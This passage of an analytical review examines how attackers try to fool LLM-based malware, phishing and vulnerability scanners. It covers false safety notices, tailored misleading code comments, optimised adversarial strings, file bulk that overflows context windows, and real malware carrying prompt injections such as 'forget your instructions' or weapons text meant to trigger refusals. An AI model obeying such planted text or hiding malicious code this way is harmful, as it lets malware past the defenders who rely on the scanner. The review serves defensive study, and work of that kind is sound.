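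The most successful emails presented the request as the next step in work already under way. For example, a colleague might ask for a password to finish an agreed migration. Tan and colleagues used this finding to produce one general set of instructions for writing phishing emails. When they changed the instructions to rely on authority and urgency instead, GPT-5.4's detection rate rose from 25% to 100%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 67% to 100%.

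The forged authority that succeeded in the logs was of a different kind. It was a note telling the analyst that someone had already checked the entry, whereas an urgent demand for a password from a manager is a textbook sign of phishing. In both settings, the text that worked looked like an ordinary part of the job.

Tan and colleagues also tested nine other models on emails written with the original general instructions. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro detected all 11 phishing emails, and Grok 4.6 detected ten. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite detected one each, and two Qwen models detected none. But GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6 also wrongly reported five each of the nine harmless emails in the same batch, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly reported four.

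## Can comments or sheer file size hide malicious code from an LLM scanner?

Large file size hides malicious code far better than generic comments do. In an experiment that Cloudflare published in April 2026, seven models caught nearly all malicious scripts under 500 KB, but on average fewer than one in five of those above 3 MB. Adding 20 false safety notices barely changed the average detection rate. Comments that respond to a particular detector's reasoning work much better than generic ones, although the evidence for them comes from small or older models.

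### False safety notices in 100 scripts

Cloudflare hosts Workers, small programs that customers run on its servers. After finding scripts with notices addressed to AI reviewers, it tested how well such notices work. The test in its *Threat report* (2026) used 100 scripts that it had already confirmed as malicious or abusive, including 52 for phishing and 35 for relaying other people's traffic. A program scattered 1 to 1,000 notices among the statements of each script.

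Cloudflare doesn't name the seven models. It labels three "frontier" and four "non-frontier", meaning faster and cheaper. With 23 versions of each script, the 18,400 calls work out to eight per version, one more than the number of models, and Cloudflare doesn't explain the extra call.

The share of scripts flagged fell most for the cheaper model with the smallest context window, from 90% of the original scripts to 67% with 20 notices and 72% with 1,000. No other model's share fell by more than five percentage points at either level. With 1,000 notices, five of the seven models flagged more scripts than before, and one rose from 65% to 91%. Cloudflare attributes this increase to the models treating the repetition as a sign of fraud.

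Cloudflare also translated the notices into Estonian, Arabic, Chinese and Russian. At 1,000 notices, switching from English to Russian raised one cheaper model's detection rate from 68% to 82%, while switching to Estonian lowered another's from 91% to 85%. Many of the other differences were only a few scripts out of 100, about as much as identical runs can differ. The second frontier model's rates were similar in English (68%), Chinese (69%) and Arabic (67%), although Cloudflare reports that it was biased against Chinese and Arabic.

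At the highest volumes, two frontier models sometimes returned garbled text or a refusal instead of a verdict. A system that fails open would then let the script through. Cloudflare doesn't report how often this happened. Both models' detection rates rose at 1,000 notices. If those rates leave out invalid replies, part of the rise could come from dropping scripts the models would have missed.

The test also contained no harmless scripts. A higher detection rate may therefore mean that a model is better at telling malicious scripts from harmless ones, or just that it flags more scripts of any kind. A model that flagged every file with Russian comments would do well on this test, but it would also flag harmless Russian software.

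### Do notices work best below 1% of a file?

Cloudflare concludes that notices are most effective at hiding malicious code when they make up less than 1% of a file. The detection rate for those files was 53.3%, compared with 67.3% for the original scripts. It was about 98% or higher when notices made up more than a quarter of the file.

But this ratio depends on file size as well as the number of notices. A 3 MB file can hold 30 KB of notices before they reach 1%, while a file that is one-quarter notices is probably fairly small. So the low-ratio group must contain many large files, and the models missed most large files even without notices.

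| File size | Scripts | No notices | 1 notice | 20 notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

Without notices, the 67 scripts up to 3 MB had an average detection rate of about 91%. Suppose the notices had no effect at all, and let $x$ be the share of files over 3 MB in the low-ratio group. The group's detection rate would be

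$$17.6x+91(1-x)$$

This equals 53.3 when $x$ is about 0.51. Cloudflare doesn't publish the make-up of the group, but half is plausible because the largest scripts are a third of the collection and would stay below 1% in most versions. Many small scripts would leave the group after a few notices.

The table above roughly controls for size, which the ratio comparison doesn't. Within each size range, adding 20 notices changed the detection rate by between −7.2 and +4.9 points, and the largest drop comes from only three scripts. Weighted by the number of scripts, the average detection rate was 66.8% with no notices, 65.1% with one and 66.9% with 20. Size therefore seems to explain most of the supposed 1% effect. It probably also explains most of the near-perfect detection at high ratios, because the models already caught 94% to 100% of scripts under 500 KB.

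One model's drop from 90% to 67% also involves large files. With 20 notices, all the models together made only about three mistakes on the 54 scripts under 500 KB, so at least 30 of the 33 scripts that this model missed must have been larger. Before the notices, it had missed only ten scripts, so it must have caught at least 23 of the 33 largest, although it could read only about 376 KB of each. The other models caught roughly a tenth of them. Perhaps this model was flagging large, incomplete files on weak evidence, and a few reassuring sentences were enough to change its verdict.

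### Comments that answer the detector

Fixed comments also had little effect on vulnerability detection. For *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote 100 sample programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one flaw. Some versions included false comments, such as claims that a security team had approved the code or that another system already checked the input.

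Across eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, detection rates changed by between −5 and +4 points, and no change was statistically significant. A test on 100 programs could easily miss a real drop of five points, but it would have revealed a large one. More elaborate comments, with named reviewers or references to real security standards, were no better at lowering detection on the 30 programs that contained them.

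In *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) got very different results by letting the attacker read the detector's explanations. (Their method is unrelated to the attack of the same name on Windows programs.) An open model, Qwen3.6-27B, first wrote a working C or C++ function containing a null-pointer dereference, a flaw that can crash a program when it tries to use an empty memory reference. A detector then examined the function and explained its verdict.

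The attacking model looked for an assumption the detector's verdict depended on and wrote a comment contradicting it. For example, if the detector warned that a reference might be empty, the attacking model wrote that another part of the program always filled it in. It wrote one comment in each of ten styles, then revised each up to five times in response to the detector's new explanations.

Between 91% and 100% of the flaws that each of four detectors had originally found in 125 functions could be hidden by at least one comment. A fixed comment saying that the reference wasn't empty hid only 2.6% to 17.3% of them.

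Part of this gap arises because the adaptive attacker could try up to 60 comments on a function and needed only one to succeed, while the fixed comment was tried once. Some successes may also have been chance, since one detector recognised 105 of the flaws in one experiment and 98 in another before any attack. In a fairer comparison, with one attempt each in the same plain style, the attacker's first tailored comment succeeded 32% of the time across the four detectors, compared with about 9% for the fixed comment.

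The most effective style was a fake step-by-step security analysis, which eventually succeeded 81% of the time. Invented results from well-known analysis tools succeeded 70% to 74% of the time. Fake test logs succeeded only 46% of the time, less often than a plain note (69%). One detector's explanation was that passing tests might not cover every real situation.

Thornton tested several newer models, but not against an attacker who adapts. All four detectors that Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini or small open models, so their results don't show how effective tailored comments are against current leading models. The type of flaw probably matters too. SQL injection is often visible in the function itself, but the safety of a memory reference may depend on code that the detector can't see, which makes a false comment about that code hard to refute.

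### Changing names and adding dead code

Attackers can also insert meaningless text. In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) searched for character strings that make a model more likely to output "benign". They put these strings in comments, variable names, blocks that the compiler skips, and branches that never run.

The search changes the string one token at a time to lower the score gap $d$ from the earlier formula, averaged over ten functions. Here $d$ is the score of "vulnerable" minus the score of "benign". The search requires access to a model's internals, so the researchers ran it on an open model with 14 billion parameters and reused the strings against other models. In one comparison, random text in comments hid 13.2% of flaws and optimised text hid 91.5%.

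Of the flaws that GPT-4o had found in 5,000 flawed C and C++ functions, 87% were hidden by at least one of five variants, compared with only 44% for GPT-5-mini. An attacker who could pick the right variant for every function would cut GPT-4o's detection rate from 46% to 6% and GPT-5-mini's from 74% to 41%.

A model with a high detection rate on unaltered code may still fail after such changes. StarCoder2-15B, an open model, flagged 99% of the original functions but would have flagged only 12% in all five variants. *SoK* (2025), which compared six LLMs with an older type of language model, also found little correlation between accuracy on unaltered code and robustness.

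For malicious packages, the clearest evidence comes from tests of conventional detectors. Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, wrote a program that encodes web addresses and commands, renames functions, adds useless code and rewrites calls in equivalent forms. In 87% of cases, the altered Python packages evaded several detectors that used fixed rules or conventional machine learning.

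Training on altered packages made the researchers' own detector 2.5 times as robust. In 80 days of new PyPI packages, it found six more obfuscated malicious packages than the version without this training, but two fewer non-obfuscated ones.

An LLM may recognise a command no matter how the programmer writes the call. But encoding and useless code also make a file longer, which creates a different problem.

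### How bulk defeats a scanner

Obfuscation makes code harder to read and can multiply its length. In *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026), a common obfuscation tool expands a one-line program that prints "Hello World" from 6 tokens to 790. The paper also describes a compromised package, ai-sdk-ollama, which stored its malicious code as a list of more than 1.3 million numbers in a 4.5 MB file.

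Honest developers produce large files too. JavaScript programmers routinely use bundlers, which combine a program with the libraries it needs. A bundle can be several megabytes, with only a small fraction of the code specific to the package.

If a file exceeds the context window, the scanner can cut off the excess, but the discarded part may contain the malicious code. It can also skip the file and return no verdict, or split the file across several prompts, which may separate the code that collects a password from the code that sends it away. Even when the whole file fits, the malicious lines may be hard to notice among thousands of harmless ones.

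Cloudflare's data don't show how much each problem contributes. The highest limit for any model was 2.8 MB, so all 33 scripts above 3 MB were too large for every model, and truncation could explain much of the poor detection there. Cloudflare reports that models also missed malicious code in files they could read in full, but it doesn't give a separate detection rate for these.

Noirot Ferrand and colleagues measured how often scanners skip large files. They collected 4,884 JavaScript files from packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry, and selected the 512 with more than 25,000 tokens, of which 166 were malicious. Existing scanning workflows analysed only 69.1% to 85.7% of these large files, depending on the model and method. The researchers counted unscanned files as benign because npm is too large for people to check them all.

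### How CASHEWS shrinks a file

CASHEWS is a program that shortens JavaScript files before an LLM reads them. All four of its creators are affiliated with Socket, which sells a package scanner. Socket also funded the work, and its staff labelled the packages.

CASHEWS first looks for known forms of obfuscation, such as encoded text or strings stored in a shuffled list, and replaces them with readable code. One layer of obfuscation often hides another, so it repeats this for up to 20 rounds. Some strings appear only when part of the file runs, so CASHEWS runs that part in an isolated environment with strict limits on time and memory.

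Next, CASHEWS separates the file into modules, using the markers that most bundlers leave around each library. It also extracts any string that contains JavaScript. A scanner can then reuse an earlier verdict on a common library instead of analysing it again.

The slicing step removes code that seems irrelevant. CASHEWS starts from sensitive operations, such as sending data over the network or running a command, and works backwards to find the statements that could affect them. For example, if a line sends a variable to a website, the slice keeps the code that put a password in that variable and drops a function that only formats dates. When the analysis finds no sensitive operation or can't follow the program safely, CASHEWS keeps the original code.

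Finally, abbreviation replaces very long names with short ones and cuts the middle out of long strings and lists, leaving a note of how much it removed. It keeps the beginning and end of long web addresses, because the domain may be important evidence.

These steps reduce the token count by very different amounts. Decoding cut it by a median of only 0.3%, but the later steps need decoded code. Slicing worked on just 27% of the large files and often failed because the code was too complex. Its median reduction was 0.6%. Abbreviation took less than a second on a typical file and removed a median of 19% of the tokens, and at least 76% for a tenth of the files.

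If a file is still too long after these steps, CASHEWS sends only the three units with the most sensitive operations and data sources. The table shows the results with this fallback on the 512 large files. The multi-stage method prompts the model to criticise and refine its first analysis.

| Method and model | Files analysed | Malicious files missed | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, GPT-5 nano | 69.5% → 100.0% | 36.7% → 21.1% | 1.2% → 2.9% |
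| Single prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.7% → 100.0% | 34.9% → 19.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Single prompt, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 69.7% → 100.0% | 34.3% → 15.7% | 0.0% → 0.9% |
| Multi-stage, GPT-5 nano | 69.1% → 98.8% | 30.1% → 16.3% | 1.2% → 2.6% |
| Multi-stage, GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.7% → 99.4% | 28.3% → 20.5% | 0.9% → 0.9% |
| Multi-stage, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 69.1% → 100.0% | 40.4% → 22.3% | 0.0% → 0.9% |

The largest improvement was 18.6 points, for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which missed about 26 of the 166 malicious files instead of 57. Most of the gain seems to come from scanning files that the original workflow skipped. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues also compared verdicts on the same files before and after shortening. Shortening corrected 27 misses but introduced 18 with the single-prompt method, and corrected 16 but introduced 13 with the multi-stage method.

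Reading more files also costs more. The researchers estimate that shorter inputs save a net 34.6%, but with the three-unit fallback, the total token cost rose for all six combinations in the table. For GPT-5.6 Luna with a single prompt, the cost nearly doubled, from $6.26 to $12.07. Preprocessing took a median of 30 seconds per large file.

### What is lost when code is removed

Preprocessing can make detection worse for smaller files. Across all 4,884 files, the multi-stage method with GPT-5.6 Luna missed 9.5% of malicious files in their original form and 13.2% after shortening, a difference of roughly 90 files. GPT-5 nano's miss rate with the same method rose from 10.5% to 14.4%. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues conclude that CASHEWS is mainly suitable for large files. An operator could therefore shorten only the files that don't fit comfortably in the model's context window.

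An attacker who knows how CASHEWS works can try to make it remove the malicious code. They might put the code in the middle of a long string, where abbreviation would delete it. They might also use a sensitive operation that CASHEWS doesn't recognise and add harmless code containing operations it does recognise, so that slicing keeps the wrong part. In a large bundle, the malicious code can be in the fourth-ranked unit, just outside the selection. The researchers found threats missed for this last reason in their own test.

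Slicing has helped a small model more, but only on code that the slicing program could analyse. In *Leveraging Code Slicing for LLMs-based Malicious NPM Package Detection*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025) traced data from sources such as system settings to sensitive operations. On 2,537 packages, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B was right 87.0% of the time when given the slices and 75.4% when given the full code in pieces of 500 tokens.

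In the full collection of more than 7,000 packages, those that relied on obfuscation or generated code while running often produced empty slices. The comparison may also favour slicing because a package counted as malicious if any piece scored at least 0.8, so dividing the full code into many pieces gave the model more chances to raise a false alarm.

Removing comments is much simpler than slicing. Cloudflare recommends it as highly effective but didn't test it in its experiment. It would keep the safety notices and tailored comments from reaching the model, but would leave misleading names and dead code in place. Cloudflare also suggests replacing variable names with neutral ones. *LLMxCPG* (2025), a vulnerability detector that reads only slices, is designed to ignore comments, so deleting them didn't change its results.

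Comments can help other detectors by describing what the code should do. Thornton found that removing them lowered the detection rate of weaker models. Adding the findings of conventional code scanners to the prompt worked better. The detection rate reached 96.9%, and the models caught 47% of the flaws they had previously missed. These figures may be optimistic, because Thornton had checked that conventional scanners could detect every flaw in the collection.

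Telling the model to distrust comments is a weaker remedy. With that instruction, Wu and Nita-Rotaru's attack still hid at least 94% of flaws from three of the four detectors, though the share fell from 95.5% to 42.3% for the fourth. Analyzing the code separately without comments, before the detector saw the full version, stopped the attack completely on one detector. The attack still succeeded 96% of the time on the detector in which several models debate the verdict, because later stages could overturn the first analysis.

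Wu and Nita-Rotaru got the best results by having another LLM delete only the comments it couldn't verify from the code. Fewer than 3% of the adversarial comments passed this filter. The attacker could revise its comments in response to the other defences but not this one, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

Deleting a false safety notice also deletes evidence that the code may be malicious. Harmless programs have little reason to carry hundreds of assurances addressed to an AI reviewer, and most models in Cloudflare's test were more likely to flag code that did. A scanner can keep this evidence by using ordinary software to find and record such notices before stripping the comments.

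## Have attackers tried this, and did it work?

Attackers have been putting text aimed at AI scanners into real malware since at least June 2025, but no public report shows that the text got an attack past a victim's defences. Researchers have published tests of AI models on only two real malware files. Two OpenAI models ignored the text in the first file. The second file, which contained text about weapons, stopped Claude from returning a verdict.

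### Early requests for a clean verdict

In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a Windows program named Skynet to VirusTotal. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a string in the program with orders for a language model to forget its instructions, act as a calculator and reply that it found no malware. The researchers gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1, and both continued analyzing it instead of following those orders.

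Skynet seems to have been an experiment. It checked for signs of a virtual machine, as malware often does to avoid analysis, but it also set up resources it never used and only printed the data it was supposed to steal. Check Point Research could only guess why the author had added the string.

In the next case, Koi Security, a company that scans software packages, found a malicious npm package posing as an add-on for ESLint, a popular tool for checking JavaScript code. Installing it sent the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys, to the attacker. Version 1.2.1 also contained an unused string with an instruction to forget everything and a claim that the code was legitimate and tested. Koi's scanner looks for attempts to manipulate AI tools and flagged the package because of this string. Koi doesn't know whether the string ever worked on any scanner.

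The Hacker News (2025) reported in December that the package was still available and had 18,988 downloads. A scanning project had flagged an earlier version as malicious in February 2024, but npm never removed the package. Vulnerability databases listed only that earlier version, so developers who installed a later one got no warning. These failures are enough to explain the package's survival, even if the string had no effect. Koi gives no date for version 1.2.1, so its text could be older than Skynet's.

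In March 2026, during routine analysis, Cloudflare flagged a script that a customer had uploaded to tunnel VPN or proxy traffic through its servers. The script contained thousands of lines of notices to AI in several languages, and it led Cloudflare to run its experiment with false safety notices. Cloudflare doesn't report whether an LLM had first judged the script benign. The experiment used Cloudflare's own notices, so it doesn't show how well the customer's notices worked.

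### Forbidden text in the Hades packages

Shai-Hulud is a family of worms that steal developers' credentials and use them to publish infected versions of the developers' own packages. Security Boulevard (2026) compares three waves of attacks from early June 2026 and lists evasion of LLM scanners only for the last, which researchers call Hades. Hades reached PyPI on 8 June.

*Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Socket's description of the technique in *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers*. The main malicious file began with a long comment, which has no effect when the program runs. The comment contained fake system instructions and material likely to violate an AI provider's safety policy. According to Endor Labs, another software security company, it filled the first 99 lines and included requests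 for instructions on making biological and nuclear weapons. All the working code was on line 101.

The file was about 5.4 MB, larger than any model in Cloudflare's experiment could read in full, so an LLM scanner might have missed the malicious code even without the comment. But a scanner that cuts off the end of a long file would still read the comment, because it came first.

Security companies disagree about what the comment was for. Socket lists several possible effects, including a refusal, a confused model and a premature verdict. StepSecurity (2026) describes it as an order to ignore the code and report the package as clean. The comment is 99 lines long, so it could contain both a forbidden request and an order to report the package as clean. StepSecurity and Endor Labs both examined version 0.8.101 of ensmallen, a Python package for analysing networks of data, but they also disagree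 about how it started the malicious code, so at least one account may be partly wrong.

### A test that produced refusals

*The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026), from the software security company JFrog, reports the most informative test of a real sample. The sample was a Shai-Hulud file that opened with text resembling classified documents about weapons. It appears to come from an npm package, so it may not be the file that the other companies found on PyPI. Cohen submitted it to models through chatbots, APIs, the coding agent Claude Code and a program for running models locally.

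Claude was blocked in every set-up. Gemini was blocked through its API, but its chatbot identified the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local Qwen model read the whole file and reported both the injected text and the hidden code.

Cohen attributes the refusals to guardrails, separate safety filters that check a model's input and output. In the blocked cases, the model had often begun to describe the suspicious code before the filter replaced its answer with a refusal. If Cohen is right, the same filter would also block a model that is better at recognising malware.

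However, Cohen doesn't report testing the file without the weapons text as a control, and a guardrail may also react to malware itself, as Gemini's seems to have done with three of Saul and colleagues' sandbox reports. Cohen also doesn't give the number of runs or the exact model versions, and warns that the results will change as providers adjust their filters.

Cohen also didn't test a complete scanning product, so it's unclear whether any would have let the file through after a refusal. Socket reports that its own AI scanner correctly described another package from the campaign, but that package didn't include the file with the comment.

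### Fake system failures in macOS.Gaslight

In another case, the attacker tried to trick an AI agent into acting as if its tools had broken down. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a program for Macs that steals browser data and a copy of the user's stored passwords, and gives the attacker remote control. Someone uploaded it to VirusTotal on 22 May 2026. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, links it to North Korea with high confidence.

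The program contains 38 fabricated system messages, about 3.5 KB of text in total. An agent analyzing the program might extract all its text, which the agent's harness would put between markers and pass to the model. Gaslight's text includes imitations of such markers, so the model may mistake the messages for notices from the harness. The messages are false reports of expired tokens, exhausted memory or disk space, repeated operation failures and security flaws. An agent that treated them as real might abandon the analysis, cut it short or refuse to continue.

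Gaslight's messages don't rely on a forbidden subject, so relaxing a safety filter wouldn't stop them. They resemble the forged structure that worked well against log summaries in Pandey and Bhujang's test, but SentinelLABS doesn't report any test of them on a model.

No static engine on VirusTotal detected the program when SentinelLABS wrote its report in June. Moonlock's *New Gaslight malware uses prompt injection to evade AI analysis* later reported that 29 vendors detected a sample. Conventional engines don't follow instructions written in English, so the initial lack of detections isn't evidence that the messages worked.

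### GuardBreaker and later cases

On 31 August, *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026) reported a similar decoy in an attack on Ukraine. The security company ESET had found it in a script used by UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, and named the technique GuardBreaker. A comment in the script contained a request for help building a nuclear weapon. The rest of the script downloaded and installed a program that the group uses to deliver more malware.

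ESET takes the comment as a sign that UAC-0099 expected its target to use AI. In other recent attacks, the group had also checked for conventional analysis tools, which fits this explanation. But adding a comment takes almost no effort, and the trick had been public since June, so the group could have copied it without knowing anything about the target's defences. ESET doesn't report testing the script on a model.

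ESET also mentions an npm package that repeated a stock chatbot phrase tens of thousands of times before its malicious code, apparently to fill the model's context window. This may be the package that, according to a Socket headline, combined prompt injection, comments that trigger safety filters and a flood of tokens. Socket describes that package as a test of AI malware scanners, so its author may have wanted to see which technique worked.

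Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*, reports Amazon's warning that attackers are beginning to probe AI-based code systems. By October, such attempts were common enough for Cisco's threat researchers to publish an overview. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, calls these attempts "AI-analysis evasion".

In a related campaign in October, attackers targeted the assistants that summarise people's email. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* covers the security company Barracuda's analysis of the campaign. Hidden text in a phishing email could lead an assistant to present the message as legitimate or urgent. The email also used other methods to get past the mail filter, including a sender address at a public-sector domain and a password-protected attachment. Barracuda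 didn't say how common the campaign was or measure how often assistants followed the hidden text.

### Have attackers switched from clean verdicts to refusals?

The table lists the six cases aimed at security analysis that have at least an approximate date. Each date is when the sample surfaced or, if that is unknown, when someone reported it.

| Date | Case | Location of the text | Effect sought | Published model test |
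|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Skynet | String in the program | Clean verdict | Failed on o3 and GPT-4.1 |
| December 2025 | Fake ESLint add-on | Unused string | Clean verdict | None |
| March 2026 | Cloudflare customer's script | Repeated notices | Clean verdict | None |
| May 2026 | macOS.Gaslight | Text in the program | Abandoned, shortened or refused analysis | None |
| June 2026 | Hades | Comment at the top of the file | Refusal, or a clean verdict according to StepSecurity | Similar file blocked in all Claude set-ups and Gemini's API |
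| August 2026 | GuardBreaker | Comment in the script | Refusal | None |

The first three attackers wanted a clean verdict, and the last three apparently wanted no verdict. If the order were random, this pattern would appear 5% of the time, because only one of the 20 ways to order three cases of each kind puts all the requests for a clean verdict first.

That looks like fairly good evidence of a change, but it depends on how one classifies Hades. If StepSecurity is right, four attackers wanted a clean verdict and two wanted no verdict at all. Two of the 15 possible orders put the "no verdict" cases at least as late as they appear here, so the probability of this happening by chance rises to 13%.

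Both calculations overstate the strength of the evidence because they test a pattern on the same cases that suggested it and assume that the attackers acted independently, although UAC-0099 may have copied Hades. Counting infected packages wouldn't help, because the 471 infected package versions that Socket listed came from a single campaign, the wider Shai-Hulud campaign, and shared code.

Attackers have a good reason to try for refusals, because they only need text that triggers a safety filter, and this can work even if the model behind the filter has recognised the malware. To get a clean verdict, they must make the model follow an instruction or accept a false claim, and both models that Check Point tested on Skynet resisted. SentinelLABS mentions leaked Shai-Hulud code containing a special string meant to stop Claude Code from analysing it, which suggests that at least one group has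 deliberately looked for ways to trigger a refusal.

Some attackers appear to have started trying to make the model refuse in 2026, but six cases are too few to show that attackers in general have stopped asking for clean verdicts.

### Why case reports say little about success

Successful evasions are less likely than failed ones to become case reports, because the defender may never look at the file again. In a hypothetical example, attackers add text to 200 malicious files and fool the scanner with 100 of them. Defenders find and report 90 of the 100 failures but only five of the successes. The success rate among published cases would be about 5%, when the true rate was 50%. The bias could easily be this large if the scanner is the main way defenders find attacks.

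Researchers find some attacks without relying on the scanner's verdict. An Apple security update led SentinelLABS to Gaslight, for example, and Koi searches directly for text meant to manipulate AI. A direct search can find an attack whether or not it would have worked, but it favours text that is easy to recognise, such as an order to forget all previous instructions. It is more likely to miss a false comment telling an AI reviewer that an installer needs administrator rights to update a driver, because that looks like ordinary documentation.

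In the experiments with phishing pages and logs, plausible claims worked better than direct instructions. The public cases may therefore overrepresent crude attempts, and attackers may already be using more effective ones that nobody has recognised as injections.

Most of the case reports also come from companies that sell security products. These companies choose which discoveries to publish, and they have more reason to publicise an attack on AI scanners in general than a failure of their own. Koi Security ends its account with an invitation to book a demonstration of its scanner. Other researchers can check the discoveries by inspecting the same packages. But the number of reports can rise because companies have started looking for text aimed at AI scanners, or because it attracts publicity, even if attackers use it no more often than before. None of the reports includes the number of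 files searched, which is needed to estimate how common the technique is.

An infection doesn't show that the injected text worked, either. The victim may have had no AI scanner, or the malicious code may have run before anyone scanned it. To show that the text changed the verdict, an investigator would need the verdict from the victim's scanner and would then have to run that scanner several times on the file without the text, because its verdict might vary between runs. None of these reports includes a verdict from a victim's scanner.

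## Do these classifiers miss threats newer than their training data?

A classifier can miss a new threat even if the attacker adds no text to it, because the model may know nothing about what happened after its knowledge cutoff. How often this happens is uncertain. In one test, GPT-4.1 caught 98.4% of the malicious packages in an older collection and 78.8% in a newer one, but the detection rate of a scanner with fixed rules fell even more. In another test, three models did slightly better on vulnerabilities published after their cutoffs than on earlier ones. In both tests, the older and newer items may have differed in ways other than age.

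### Missing facts and concept drift

Sometimes the model lacks a fact it needs. Suppose a developer asks an LLM whether a program uses any library with a known vulnerability, and researchers disclosed a flaw in one of those libraries last week. The model has no information about the disclosure, however well it analyzes code. Similarly, a phishing detector's training data won't include the domain of a company founded after training. *Clouding the Mirror* doesn't show how often this causes errors, because its main test used only brands that phishers often imitate.

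Concept drift is a change over time in what threats and harmless items look like. It makes any fixed classifier less accurate, including one that never stored facts about particular threats. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) distinguishes virtual drift from real drift. In virtual drift, the distribution of items' features, $P(X)$, changes, but the distribution of correct labels given those features, $P(Y\mid X)$, stays the same. In real drift, $P(Y\mid X)$ changes, so the same features call for a different verdict. Both can happen at once.

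A surge of malware written in a rarely used programming language would be virtual drift. The phishing pages that claim to be university research are an example of real drift, because such a claim stops being good evidence that a page is harmless once attackers copy it.

Researchers often measure the damage with the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In *Concept Drifts, Detector Evolves*, Ma, Shen and colleagues trained three conventional detectors on Android apps from 2020 and tested them on apps from the next five years. F1 scores range from 0, for a detector that catches nothing, to 1, for a perfect one. The detectors' scores fell by about 0.1 late in the first year and by about 0.3 on average after the second year.

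An LLM might suffer less from drift than these detectors because it can work out what a program does instead of relying on a fixed list of features. This helps only if new threats still behave in recognisable ways.

### Old behaviour in new malware

Malware authors can easily change a file's size or the functions it imports. They have to work harder to find new ways to hide files or to relaunch the malware whenever the computer restarts, so new malware often reuses old methods.

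Saul and colleagues give an example from the malware family fynloski, which first appeared in their data in January 2020. A decision-tree classifier trained on files from September 2019 and earlier gave one fynloski file a score of 0.36 and labelled it benign. A set of rules about sandbox behaviour caught the file because its behaviour included several things that three older families also did.

Gemini-3-Pro-Preview had written those rules. It read the sandbox reports on 4,307 malicious files from the same early period, picked out actions that seemed to distinguish them from ordinary software, and turned these into 13,998 search rules. Saul and colleagues kept 8,648 of them. Among other checks, they discarded every rule that matched a harmless file in their validation set.

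The full system, Trident, takes a majority vote between the decision tree, the rules and Gemini's verdict on the report. It runs Gemini only when the tree and the rules disagree. Over 12 months without updates, the tree's F1 score fell from 0.975 to 0.91, while Trident began and ended at 0.975. The tree raised few false alarms, so the drop means it went from missing about 5% of the malware to about 17%.

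Saul and colleagues' figures suggest that the rules stayed stable mainly because they did better on new variants of known malware families. The researchers themselves credit better results on new families. In September 2020, the last month of the test, the tree missed 15.3% of the malware from families it had seen in training and 27.0% from new ones. The rules, with Gemini deciding the unclear cases, missed 3.4% and 16.8%. New families made up 15% of that month's malware, so known families account for nearly nine-tenths of the gap between the two methods.

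In 11 of the 12 months, both methods missed a larger share of the malware from new families than from old ones, despite the new families' familiar behaviour. The rules also did badly on malware that detected the sandbox or crashed in it, because the report then contained little to match.

The table gives average results over the test months, except for Gemini alone, which Saul and colleagues tested on a random sample of 1,000 reports. The last column applies the precision formula from the first section to a base rate of 0.1%.

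| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Alarms that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 96.2% | 8.8% | 1% |
| Rules alone | 94.2% | 1.60% | 6% |
| Rules, with Gemini for unclear cases | 93.6% | 0.24% | 28% |
| Decision tree | 93.6% | 0.10% | 48% |
| Decision tree, retrained monthly | 95.8% | 0.08% | 55% |
| Trident | 96.4% | 0.03% | 76% |

Gemini alone had almost the same recall as Trident, but its false alarms would far outnumber the real detections. Trident's false positive rate corresponds to only about ten files, so the 76% is rough.

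This experiment tests drift, but it can't test the effect of a knowledge cutoff, because the malware dates from 2019 and 2020 and Gemini's training data extend several years past that. Those data may include public analyses of the same malware families. This would be data contamination, which occurs when test items or their answers appear in a model's training data. Contamination makes a model score better on older items than it would on new ones.

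Saul and colleagues told Gemini to judge from the report, gave it no web search, and inspected several dozen replies without finding any sign that it had memorised the labels of particular files. Hindsight could still have helped, less visibly, when Gemini chose which behaviours from 2019 to write rules about, because its training data may have shown which ones malware would keep using. The researchers couldn't avoid this by choosing an older model, because no model with strong enough reasoning has a training cutoff that early.

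### One model, several cutoffs

Testing the effect of a training cutoff requires knowing its date, and the date a developer states can be misleading. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) measured cutoffs by asking 35 models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week. They chose questions that a model couldn't reliably answer unless it had been trained on reports of the event. Another LLM scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one, and they used a statistical method to look for dates at which a model's average score changed abruptly.

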